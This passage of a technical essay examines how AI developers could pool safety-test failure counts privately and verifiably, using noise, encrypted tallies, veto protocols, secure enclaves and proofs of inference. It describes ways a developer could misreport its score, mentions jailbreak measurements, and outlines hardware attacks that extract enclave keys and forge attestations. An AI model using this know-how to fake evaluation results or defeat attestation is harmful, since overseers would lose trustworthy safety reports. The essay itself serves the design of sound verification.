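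A cap of 50 helps a great deal, and the developers can enforce it with a range proof from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 1,000. It changes nothing in the second round, where nobody had more than 50 failures, but in the first round D had 95, and the cap would have cut the total from 180 to 135 before any noise. The cap therefore understates the worst results, which outsiders most need to know about. Even with the cap, the typical noise is almost half the total. If other developers also averaged 22 failures, about 45 companies would have to take part for the noise to fall to 5% of the total, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that.

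For the yes/no question, the 95% range covers every possible tally from 0 to 5. If the developers rounded the noisy tally to a whole number, they would get the correct count only 39% of the time. The same noise is negligible in the election, unless the result is as close as it was at Louvain, where two votes decided whether there would be a second round.

The noise does protect D. Suppose A, B, C and E share their answers with each other and initially think D was equally likely to have said yes or no. With an exact tally, they would know D's answer. With noise at ε = 1, they can never be more than 73% sure of it. At ε = 3, the rounded tally would be right 78% of the time, but the four could become up to 95% sure of D's answer. With so few contributors, any setting that makes the tally useful also makes the protection weak.

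These numbers assume that the attacker knows every entry but one, an assumption Clark and colleagues suggest analysts might relax. An attacker who doesn't know two of the 100 firms' answers learns essentially nothing from their noisy average. Relaxing the assumption is sensible for 100 firms but riskier for five, because the attacker then needs only four firms' answers, and some of those firms may have published theirs.

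Repeating the count weakens the protection further. If D's answer stays the same for a year, four quarterly tallies at ε = 1 protect D only as well as a single tally at ε = 4. Asking two questions in one round has a similar effect if both concern the same facts.

Someone also has to generate the noise. Clark and colleagues assume a trusted curator who sees all the data, but encrypted tallies exist to avoid having one. Nielsen's 2021 doctoral thesis describes a noise distribution that several parties can produce in pieces, so no single party adds all of it. The developers or trustees could each encrypt a piece and post it with the entries. But outsiders would then need to know that the pieces were random. A trustee that wanted the industry to look good could add −60 and call it noise, and a recount would not reveal this. To keep the result as checkable as it was without noise, the developers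 would need a further proof or a way of drawing random numbers jointly.

Some harms remain however much noise is added. If all five developers do badly, a slightly noisy total still shows it. Clark and colleagues mention that companies may also fear that an industry-wide figure will become evidence for regulating them. Differential privacy does not protect against that, because the figure would be much the same without any one company's data. This is good for the public, since the figure is supposed to inform people about the industry, but it gives developers a reason to refuse to take part.

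### Two attempts to do better with small groups

Two MIT theses looked for privacy methods that suit SCRAM's small number of participants. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) studies the count function, which returns how many contributors meet some condition, as the developers' yes/no tally does. Because SCRAM has few contributors and its users can't tolerate much noise in a count, Pence designed a substitute for differential privacy called deniable privacy. Pence concludes that it strikes the right balance between accuracy and privacy for SCRAM and would be useful for other pooled data. The name fits the developers' problem, which is that after a tally of 5 out of 5, none of them can deny having said yes.

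Two years later, Magrefty set stricter standards for SCRAM. These standards draw on differential privacy and on predicate singling out, a test of whether an attacker can use the results to write a description that fits exactly one participant. Magrefty found that existing methods failed on small datasets and then proposed two new ones.

The first turns whole numbers into yes/no questions and applies randomized response, an old survey technique for asking about embarrassing topics. For example, the developers could ask, "Did you have more than 20 failures?" Each developer privately uses a random number to decide whether to answer truthfully or give the opposite answer. At ε = 1, it would tell the truth 73% of the time. Since everyone knows this percentage, they can correct the tally for it.

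Randomized response works well with encrypted tallies, because each developer scrambles its answer before encrypting it. Even if all the trustees and all the other developers conspired against D, they would learn only D's scrambled answer. But the corrected tally would typically be off by about 2.1 developers out of five, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at the same ε. Randomized response also makes lying easier, because a developer with 45 failures can always enter "no" and nobody can show that it ignored its random number.

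Magrefty's second method groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster, which preserves the overall spread. The developers' counts fall into a low cluster of 7, 12 and 16 and a high one of 30 and 45. If they published an exact average of 37.5 for the high cluster, B could double it, subtract its own 30 and get D's 45. B could not have worked this out alone from a single total. Requiring at least three members per cluster would prevent it, but five developers can't form two clusters of three, so they would have to publish a single total. Clustering also requires comparing the counts, which additive encryption doesn't allow.

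Neither method protects a single count among five companies. Magrefty concludes that the two make private computation on small datasets feasible, which may be true of SCRAM's data. Clark and colleagues put more weight on choosing questions for which no possible answer would embarrass a particular firm. In their survey, they suggest counting how many firms have patched more than half of their computers. Even if none has, each firm can say that it managed 49%. The developers could likewise count how many of them had more than 20 failures instead of how many had any. They should ask only a few such questions, since each one adds to what people can infer.

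### The old rule of five in US antitrust law

US competition authorities once had a numerical rule for pooling companies' figures. They were worried about collusion more than embarrassment, since companies that can see each other's prices or output can coordinate without ever meeting. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the rule for surveys of prices and pay in health care, and other industries came to rely on it. Vote, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, set out the conditions in the 1996 version:

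- a third party runs the survey
- the data are more than three months old
- at least five providers contribute to each statistic, and none accounts for more than 25% of it
- the results are aggregated enough that recipients can't identify whose data they are seeing

Companies that met these conditions could normally expect the agencies to leave them alone. The five developers just meet the minimum, but D's 45 failures make up 41% of the total of 110, and B's 30 make up 27%. D might argue that it contributed exactly 20% of the data behind the failure rate, because each developer ran 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts. That might satisfy the rule's wording, but the larger D's share of the failures, the closer the total is to D's own count.

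The 25% limit would also be hard to apply to encrypted entries, because nobody knows the shares until the total is published, and then each developer knows only its own. If the trustees withheld a total because one developer had exceeded the limit, they would reveal that it had done much worse than the rest.

The Justice Department withdrew the rule on 3 February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that algorithms had blurred the distinction between aggregated and individual data, and that using an intermediary can make an exchange more harmful. Amato, Baker and Kim (2023), in *Searching for Safe Harbor*, say the old conditions are still sensible precautions, but the agencies now judge each exchange on its facts.

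No new rule has taken its place. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and that information sharing was among the topics they raised. They were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have issued them by early December.

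The best indication of what the government will accept is a settlement from May 2026 with Agri Stats, a company that collected prices, costs and production figures from competing meat processors and sent them back detailed reports. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) calls it the Justice Department's most detailed account so far of where benchmarking ends and unlawful sharing begins. Its numerical limits are looser than the old rule:

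| | Old rule (withdrawn 2023) | Agri Stats reports | New price categories at an Agri Stats subsidiary | Developers' second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum contributors | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest share allowed | 25% | 70% | 50% | D has 41% |
| Minimum age of data | Three months | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | None among the conditions for adding a category | Up to the developers |

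D would pass both of the newer limits. But the settlement needed a court's approval and binds only Agri Stats. It also required the company to stop reporting most data on individual companies and plants, accept an outside monitor and sell its reports to anyone in the United States. The Justice Department has argued in other cases that aggregation alone doesn't make an exchange lawful, and that courts should ask whether the exchange would tend to suppress competition.

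An encrypted tally has a clear advantage over Agri Stats' reports because the developers' total would be public from the start. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to restaurants and grocery stores, and the Justice Department described sharing with competitors but not with the wider market as "a significant red flag". Failures on a safety test are also less closely related to prices and output than the cost of raising a chicken is.

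The case is less reassuring in other ways. According to the complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, Agri Stats audited its data, which reduced distrust among competitors and made it easier for them to coordinate. Outsiders would want a joint safety figure to be audited too. The complaint also quotes a chicken producer's chief executive, who told investors in 2009 that Agri Stats' information showed that nobody was going to "ramp up" production. A tally of 0 on a dangerous capability could give AI developers similar comfort, since each would learn that no rival had reached it yet.

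This matters because AI companies are already suspected of coordinating. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said rivals should be allowed to agree on a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Within a week a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

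A joint count of test failures is a much smaller step than an agreed slowdown, and probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most opposed an exemption even for that, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The developers could request one before their first count. Their case would be stronger if they published every total to everyone at the same time, waited at least 45 days after testing, and excluded questions about prices, release dates and future training plans.

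## Safety questions that a sum cannot answer

Totals are enough to decide an election because the candidate with the most votes wins, but safety questions are more often about the worst model. In the second round, the five developers had 12, 30, 7, 45 and 16 failures, or 110 in total, and the published failure rate was 2.2%. The rate would be the same if four developers had 2 failures each and the fifth had 102, but the fifth developer's model would then fail about one time in ten.

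Real models can differ by much more than that. NIST found that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for US reference models. If four developers had a rate of 8% and a fifth had 94%, the average would be about 25%, which doesn't match the rate of any of them.

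### Averages, spread and counts above a line

Developers can learn more from a sum by choosing carefully what they encrypt. *Prio* (2017) describes a system for adding up private data from many devices. It gives encodings for common statistics, and most of these encodings also work with encrypted tallies. The average, 22 failures, needs no new encoding.

To measure the spread, each developer encrypts both its count and the square of its count. The squares add up to 3,374, an average of 674.8. Subtracting 484, the square of the average count, leaves a variance of 190.8, which gives a standard deviation of 13.8. The alternative case with one developer at 102 has the same total but a standard deviation of 40, so the spread distinguishes the two cases.

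D could make the spread look smaller by entering 1,500 instead of 2,025 as the square of its count, 45, so it needs to prove that its second entry is the square of its first. To make the second entry, D can raise both values of its first entry to the power 45, which turns the hidden 45 into 45 × 45, and then mix in fresh randomness. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the power D used equals the number hidden in the first entry.

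The total and the variance also reveal an upper limit on the highest count. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations above their average, so outsiders know that nobody had more than 49 failures. B can subtract its own 30 from the total and 900 from the sum of squares, and a similar calculation then shows that no rival had more than 45, which is D's count. If the developers also published the sums of the counts' cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers, anyone could work out all five counts.

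Counts above a line are easier to read. Each developer encrypts a 1 for every line it has reached and a 0 for the rest:

| Developer | 10 or more | 20 or more | 30 or more | 40 or more | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (30) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (45) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E (16) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

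The trustees decrypt only the bottom row. Subtracting each total from the one before it gives a histogram: one developer had 0 to 9 failures, two had 10 to 19, none had 20 to 29, one had 30 to 39 and one had 40 to 49. The median number of failures is therefore between 10 and 19.

D might enter 45 in the sum but set its flag for 40 or more to 0. To prevent this, the developers can use a hundred flags, one for every ten failures up to 1,000. Anyone can add up D's encrypted flags, multiply by ten to get an encrypted 40, and subtract that from D's encrypted count. D then proves that the remainder, 5, is between 0 and 9. If D had set the flag for 40 to 0, the remainder would be 15, which is outside that range. D also has to prove that every flag is 0 or 1 and that no 1 follows a 0.

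An exact median needs a flag for every possible count. *Prio* proves that no much shorter encoding can work in general, which is a serious limit when millions of phones send data. Five developers could manage a thousand entries each, but the result would reveal their individual counts (7, 12, 16, 30 and 45) without names, which is the disclosure they avoided by adding instead of shuffling.

### Is any developer above the line?

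Sometimes the public only needs to know whether anyone has crossed a threshold. The trustees can answer this without learning how many developers have. Before decrypting the tally, they raise both of its values to a secret random power. This multiplies the hidden total by the same random number, so a total of 0 stays 0 and any other total becomes random.

In the second round the encrypted tally was (9, 18). Raising it to a secret power of 4 gives (6, 4) modulo 23, which the trustees decrypt to 3, or 2^8. The hidden number, 8, is not zero, so somebody said yes. It could have come from two yes answers and a power of 4, or from one yes and a power of 8. Nobody can tell which if each trustee contributes part of the random power and keeps that part secret.

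The developers can also do without trustees. Hao, Ryan and Zieliński (2010), in *Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion*, designed a protocol, now called the Open Vote Network, in which the masks cancel each other out:

1. Each developer picks a secret number x and posts 2^x, with a proof that it knows x.
2. Each developer multiplies together the values from everyone before it in the list and divides by the values from everyone after it. It raises the result to its own secret power to get its mask. For a no it posts the mask, and for a yes it posts twice the mask, in both cases with an either/or proof.

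With the answers from the second round, modulo 23, this gives:

| Developer | Secret x | Posted first | Combined value | Mask | Answer | Posted second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| E | 4 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The five masks multiply to 1, because every pair of secrets occurs twice in the exponents, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Anyone can therefore multiply the last column to get 4, which is 2^2 and means two yes answers. There is no decryption key to steal or lose. To unmask D, the other four developers would all have to pool their secrets, but together they could already work out D's answer by subtracting their own answers from the total.

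The method works only if all five finish. If E posts its first value and then disappears, the other masks don't cancel and there is no total. E could also wait until the others have posted, work out the result in private and then decide whether to take part. *BBB-Voting* (2020) deals with both problems. The remaining participants can recover from a fixed number of dropouts without starting again, and an authority adds a public dummy vote after the deadline, so no participant can complete the count early.

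The Open Vote Network grew out of an earlier protocol for vetoes, which Hao and Zieliński presented in 2006 in *A 2-Round Anonymous Veto Protocol*. The first round is the same in both protocols. In the second round of the veto protocol, a developer that doesn't object posts its mask, while a developer that objects raises its combined value to a fresh random power and posts the result instead.

The developers might ask whether any of them had 40 or more failures. They would need new secrets for each question, but this example reuses the ones in the table. A, B, C and E post their masks, 9, 3, 6 and 16. D, which had 40 or more failures, objects by raising its mask, 13, to the power 5 and posting the result, 4. The product of all five numbers is 18. Without an objection it would have been 1, so everyone knows that at least one developer had 40 or more failures. A second objection would only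 have produced a different random number. The last developer to post cannot cancel an objection, because it must prove that it knows the power it used, and finding a power that brings the product back to 1 would require solving a discrete logarithm.

D can also use the protocol to learn whether anyone else objected. If D replaces its 4 with its real mask, 13, and multiplies again, the product is 1, which means nobody else did. *PriVeto*, by Bag, Azad and Hao, removes this advantage by making participants commit to their answers in the first round, which also stops the last participant from changing its answer after seeing the result. Even if the other four conspire against D, they learn nothing about its answer as long as one of them also objected. If none of them did, the result reveals D's answer.

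Anonymity makes an objection less useful, though. A regulator would know that some developer had crossed the line but not which one to inspect. A developer could also object falsely, perhaps to cast suspicion on its rivals, and nobody could trace the objection to it.

### Finding the highest count

Participants can find the highest count through repeated vetoes. *SEAL* (Bag, Hao and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for auctions without an auctioneer. The bidders first commit to their bids in binary. They then take one digit at a time, starting with the most significant, and use a veto to check whether any remaining bidder has a 1 there.

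For failure counts up to 1,000, the binary digits are worth 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. Nobody has a 1 until the digit worth 32, where only D does. The other four can no longer have the highest count, so they must enter 0 for every remaining digit, and a zero-knowledge proof enforces this without revealing who has dropped out. D's remaining digits add 8, 4 and 1, for a total of 45. Without the rule, B and E would have entered 1 for the digit worth 16, and B and C for the digit worth 2, making the result 63, which is higher than any of the counts.

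This takes ten vetoes one after another. *Cryptobazaar* (Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) runs all the vetoes at once, using the questions "is your bid at least 1?", "at least 2?" and so on. In the paper's test with 128 bidders and 1,024 possible prices, an auction took less than half a second, and each bidder sent and received about 32 kilobytes. Five developers with counts up to 1,000 would be an easier case.

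The incentives are less favourable than in an auction. The highest bidder wants to win and comes forward with a proof to claim the prize, but no developer wants to have the most failures. If D enters 0, the protocol announces a maximum of 30, so D hides its own result and also learns the highest count among its rivals. A false entry from D would lower the average if the protocol computed a sum, but here it removes the one result the protocol was meant to find.

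An honest maximum also reveals a lot. It publishes D's exact count without D's name, but people in the industry would have only five names to guess from. A, B, C and E would each know that the count belonged to one of their four rivals, and each could clear itself publicly by proving that its own count was lower.

| Published output | Second-round result | What outsiders learn about the worst result | What the calculation needs |
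|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 110 | Between 22 and 110 | Addition |
| Total and variance | 110 and 190.8 | At most 49 | Addition and a proof for each square |
| Histogram in tens | 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 | Between 40 and 49 | Addition and a list of flags |
| Did anyone have 40 or more? | Yes | At least 40 | One veto |
| Maximum | 45 | Exactly 45 | Ten vetoes in turn, or about 1,000 at once |
| Ranking with names | D, B, E, A, C | It was D's | Comparisons between hidden numbers |

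A veto at a threshold set in advance seems best for most safety questions, because it gives outsiders the warning they need without publishing anyone's count. The histogram is more useful for tracking the industry over time, but it gives more clues about individual developers.

### Rankings and other calculations

Ranking requires comparing hidden numbers, as in Branwen's contest between two countries' AIs, and addition can't do that. General secure multiparty computation can calculate almost anything. *Coercion-resistance in electronic voting* (Yang, 2023) lists three popular approaches to it: secret sharing, fully homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits, in which one party scrambles a whole calculation so that another can run it blindly.

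In the secret-sharing approach, each developer gives Shamir shares of its count to several servers. The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. They can build any other calculation from additions and multiplications.

Tassa and Dery (2024), in *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, use this for ranked votes. To test whether a hidden number x is positive, the servers multiply it by −2 modulo a prime and check whether the result is odd. To compare D with B, they subtract 30 from 45 to get a hidden 15. Modulo 2,003, −2 × 15 is 1,973, which is odd, so D had more failures. If the order were reversed, x would be −15 and the result would be 30, which is even.

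Finding that last digit without revealing the number takes the most computation. For a prime of this size, Tassa and Dery's formula gives 1,024 multiplications and 13 rounds of messages. Ranking five developers requires comparing ten pairs, which takes about 10,000 multiplications, but the servers can compare all ten pairs in the same 13 rounds. If each round took a tenth of a second, the messages would take less than two seconds.

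The servers' honesty is a bigger issue than speed. Tassa and Dery assume that every server follows the protocol and that fewer than half collude to recover the entries.

The trustees of an encrypted tally can compare encrypted numbers themselves without outsiders having to trust them to count correctly. They work on one encrypted binary digit at a time, using a joint procedure that tests whether two digits are both 1, and post a proof of each step. A program that does this for the Schulze method, which ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs, took a couple of minutes with five candidates and about nine hours with 20 candidates and 1,024 voters. An earlier program based on Paillier encryption took more than nine days for 20 candidates. Five developers with one count each would need only a small fraction of that work.

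Fully homomorphic encryption, usually built on lattices, allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. The developers could post their entries and leave, and a single server could calculate an encrypted maximum or ranking for the trustees to decrypt. Multiplication makes the errors in lattice entries grow much faster than addition does, so the server regularly has to refresh the entries, which is slow. The calculation uses only public data, so outsiders with enough computing power could repeat it. A group of five is small, which matters because Novakovic and colleagues consider general multiparty computation and fully homomorphic encryption either impractical for auctions or limited to small ones.

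These methods can also keep the total secret. Tassa and Dery point out that a full tally can embarrass people in small elections. If Alice promised to vote for Bob and Bob got no votes, Bob knows she broke her promise. Voting researchers call a system that publishes only the final decision "tally-hiding". The developers could similarly publish only whether the industry's failure rate was above 2%.

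### Scores from different tests

These calculations assume that a failure means the same thing at every company, but developers choose their own prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading methods. Even the yes/no question may mean different things at different companies, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. If each developer applies its own threshold, a result of "two of five" adds up answers to five different questions.

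The number of attempts can affect the result more than the model does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method chose the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, while the older one got a single answer. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. If each of the developers' 1,000 prompts had a 1% chance of causing a failure on each attempt, a developer that tried each prompt once would report about 10 prompts that caused a failure, and one that tried each ten times would report about 96.

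Graders add their own errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and an automatic grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are still 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The prompts may be poor too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test prompts about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, might break them for seven, and would not for two. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang at the network company Cisco found that tests with single prompts and tests with longer conversations ranked the same models differently.

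Dangerous-capability scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when OpenAI changed two settings. A developer with a basic harness could therefore honestly answer that its model was below a danger threshold, while a rival with an equally capable model and a better harness answered that its model was above it.

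The developers therefore need to agree on a protocol that covers the prompts, attempts, tools, grader and model settings before they encrypt anything. They can post a hash of it on the bulletin board with the question. Outside testers already use common protocols for models they can access. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applied the same tests to seven models from several companies. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, used its own tests and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US reference models. Reports like these name each model, so an encrypted count is most useful for unreleased models and tests that outsiders can't run.

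Using the same harness for everyone makes scores comparable, but as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, it can badly underestimate what a model could do with better software, which is what matters for a danger threshold. Each developer could submit two encrypted numbers, one from the common set-up and one from the strongest test it can devise. The common numbers are suitable for adding, averaging and ranking. The others are better suited to a veto, where a single yes is enough, because in a sum or a maximum the developer that tested its model hardest would look the most dangerous.

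## Tying an encrypted score to a real test of the real model

An agreed protocol helps only if the developers follow it. Developer D had 45 failures in the second round, and it has several ways to enter 5 instead. It could skip the prompts that cause trouble, test a more cautious model than the one it sells, run the test repeatedly and keep the best result, or just encrypt a different number. To believe D's entry, the other developers and the public need evidence that:

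- D ran the agreed test, with the agreed prompts, settings and grader
- the model was the one D actually uses
- D ran all 1,000 prompts and counted every failure
- the number D encrypted is the number the test produced

The range proof on D's entry covers none of this. An outside tester could watch the whole process and vouch for it, but the tester would learn D's count, and D might learn the tester's private prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private: the developer's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and the evaluator's unpublished questions.

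Two technologies could replace the witness. A secure enclave can run the test on sealed hardware and sign the result. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer.

### How an enclave vouches for its software

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each enclave chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so someone who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

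Outsiders also need to know which program is running inside the enclave, and *Double Blind Evals* explains how they can find out. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes, called the measurement, change if anyone alters a single character of the program.

Nobody can work out what a program does from its hash, so its developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, which means that building it again gives exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

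A participant sends the enclave a random number. The chip then signs an attestation containing this number, the measurement and a public key that the enclave has just created. The participant checks that the attestation contains her number, so nobody can replay an old one. She also checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one she expects. She then encrypts her data with the public key, so only this enclave, running this software, can read it.

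Correctly attested software can still be unsafe. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could change the test program after the chip has signed the measurement. Enclave systems therefore disable remote login, along with keyboards and screens. The processor's firmware is closed-source, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild it. Users have to trust the manufacturer's firmware, but they already trust the manufacturer to sign the attestations.

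### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of one of Anthropic's own models. It used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support enclaves.

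Both organisations approved the code in advance. The enclave sent the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, then shut down. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run. The test put only five questions to GPT-2, so it says little about how long a real evaluation would take, but most of the time went on people reading each other's code.

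The 2026 trial used real secrets for both the model weights and the test prompts. Google DeepMind announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not publish. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The enclave, hosted in Google's cloud, consisted of an Intel processor with TDX memory encryption and one 80 GB H100.

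*Double Blind Evals* sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to work together and prepare their code and secret data.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
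5. Each side uploads its code and data, and may black out trade secrets in the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

Blacked-out code could hide a command that sends the prompts to Google. The software therefore checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works if a developer writes its model code entirely with open-source libraries, because most of the secrets are in how the developer combines the functions.

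Gemini's code didn't meet that condition. Replacing Google's proprietary components was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Attestation had two further weaknesses. Outsiders can read the source of the enclave's operating system but can't reproduce the individual builds, because private signing keys go into them. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

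AVERI mainly wanted to keep its prompts from Google, and it may reasonably have thought Google unlikely to cheat. Rivals in a joint count would instead be relying on the attestation to show that Google reported its own score honestly, so they should not accept a check that Google's services perform. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, so a smaller cloud provider or a government data centre would be a better host.

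The pilot paper cites a 2023 figure from Nvidia for the enclave's expected slowdown, which is less than 5%. It reports no measurement of its own and no scores. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them outside the enclave, where the chip can't attest to the count of failures. A tally would need an automatic grader running inside the enclave.

### Binding a score to a model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that comes closer to what the developers need. Their enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the three hashes to the result. It then publishes the statement in a public log much like the bulletin board. Outsiders can tell that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test without seeing the model or the questions.

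The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and the enclave only about doubled the cost. Even at that speed, a developer could run 1,000 prompts, with answers averaging 500 tokens, in about three days for $29. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could cut the overhead to a factor of five.

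The model fit into memory only with its weights rounded to four bits each. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this compressed model got 51.4% right, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU server, partly because the server also allowed longer prompts. A test of dangerous knowledge run on the compressed model would have understated what the full model knows. A large frontier model doesn't fit on one GPU either, so its developers would need a cluster of linked enclaves, which is the planned next step after the 2026 pilot. OpenMined warned after the first trial that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

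### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves protect secrets much better from a computer's software than from a person who can open the case. Schnabl and colleagues mention memory aliasing, in which a modified memory module makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, letting an attacker tamper with the enclave's stored data. AMD released a firmware fix. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three more attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

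The first, Battering RAM, costs about $50 to build and creates the same kind of aliasing after the computer's start-up checks have finished. The other two, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observe memory traffic. These chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an attacker can compare ciphertexts to work out secret keys. WireTap extracted a signing key from Intel's older SGX enclaves. TEE.fail extracted keys from newer machines for less than $1,000, then used them to forge attestations for Intel's TDX and undermine those for Nvidia's GPUs, both of which the 2026 pilot relied on. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers who have physical access.

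This risk is tolerable in ordinary cloud computing, because the cloud company that holds the machine has little reason to attack its customers. It is more serious for a joint count. If D keeps the enclave in its own data centre, it has the machine, skilled engineers and a motive, and extracting just one key would let it sign any count it likes. An independent host would make such an attack much harder.

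The developers could also run each test on chips from two manufacturers and require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both enclaves. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, breaking either enclave would be enough to leak the model, so this protection against forgery also increases the risk that the weights are stolen.

### Proving the computation instead

To use a zero-knowledge proof of inference, a developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It later publishes a proof that the committed model produced a certain answer to a certain prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and the method does not depend on special chips.

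This can work because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose a developer claims that

| A | | B | | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | × | 5, 6 | = | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | | 7, 8 | | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of B, which gives 5 + 18 = 23 and 7 + 24 = 31. Combining the columns of A using 23 and 31 gives 85 and 193. Combining the columns of C using 1 and 3 gives the same two numbers, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing the full product takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. Practical proof systems link together more elaborate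 random checks so that the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

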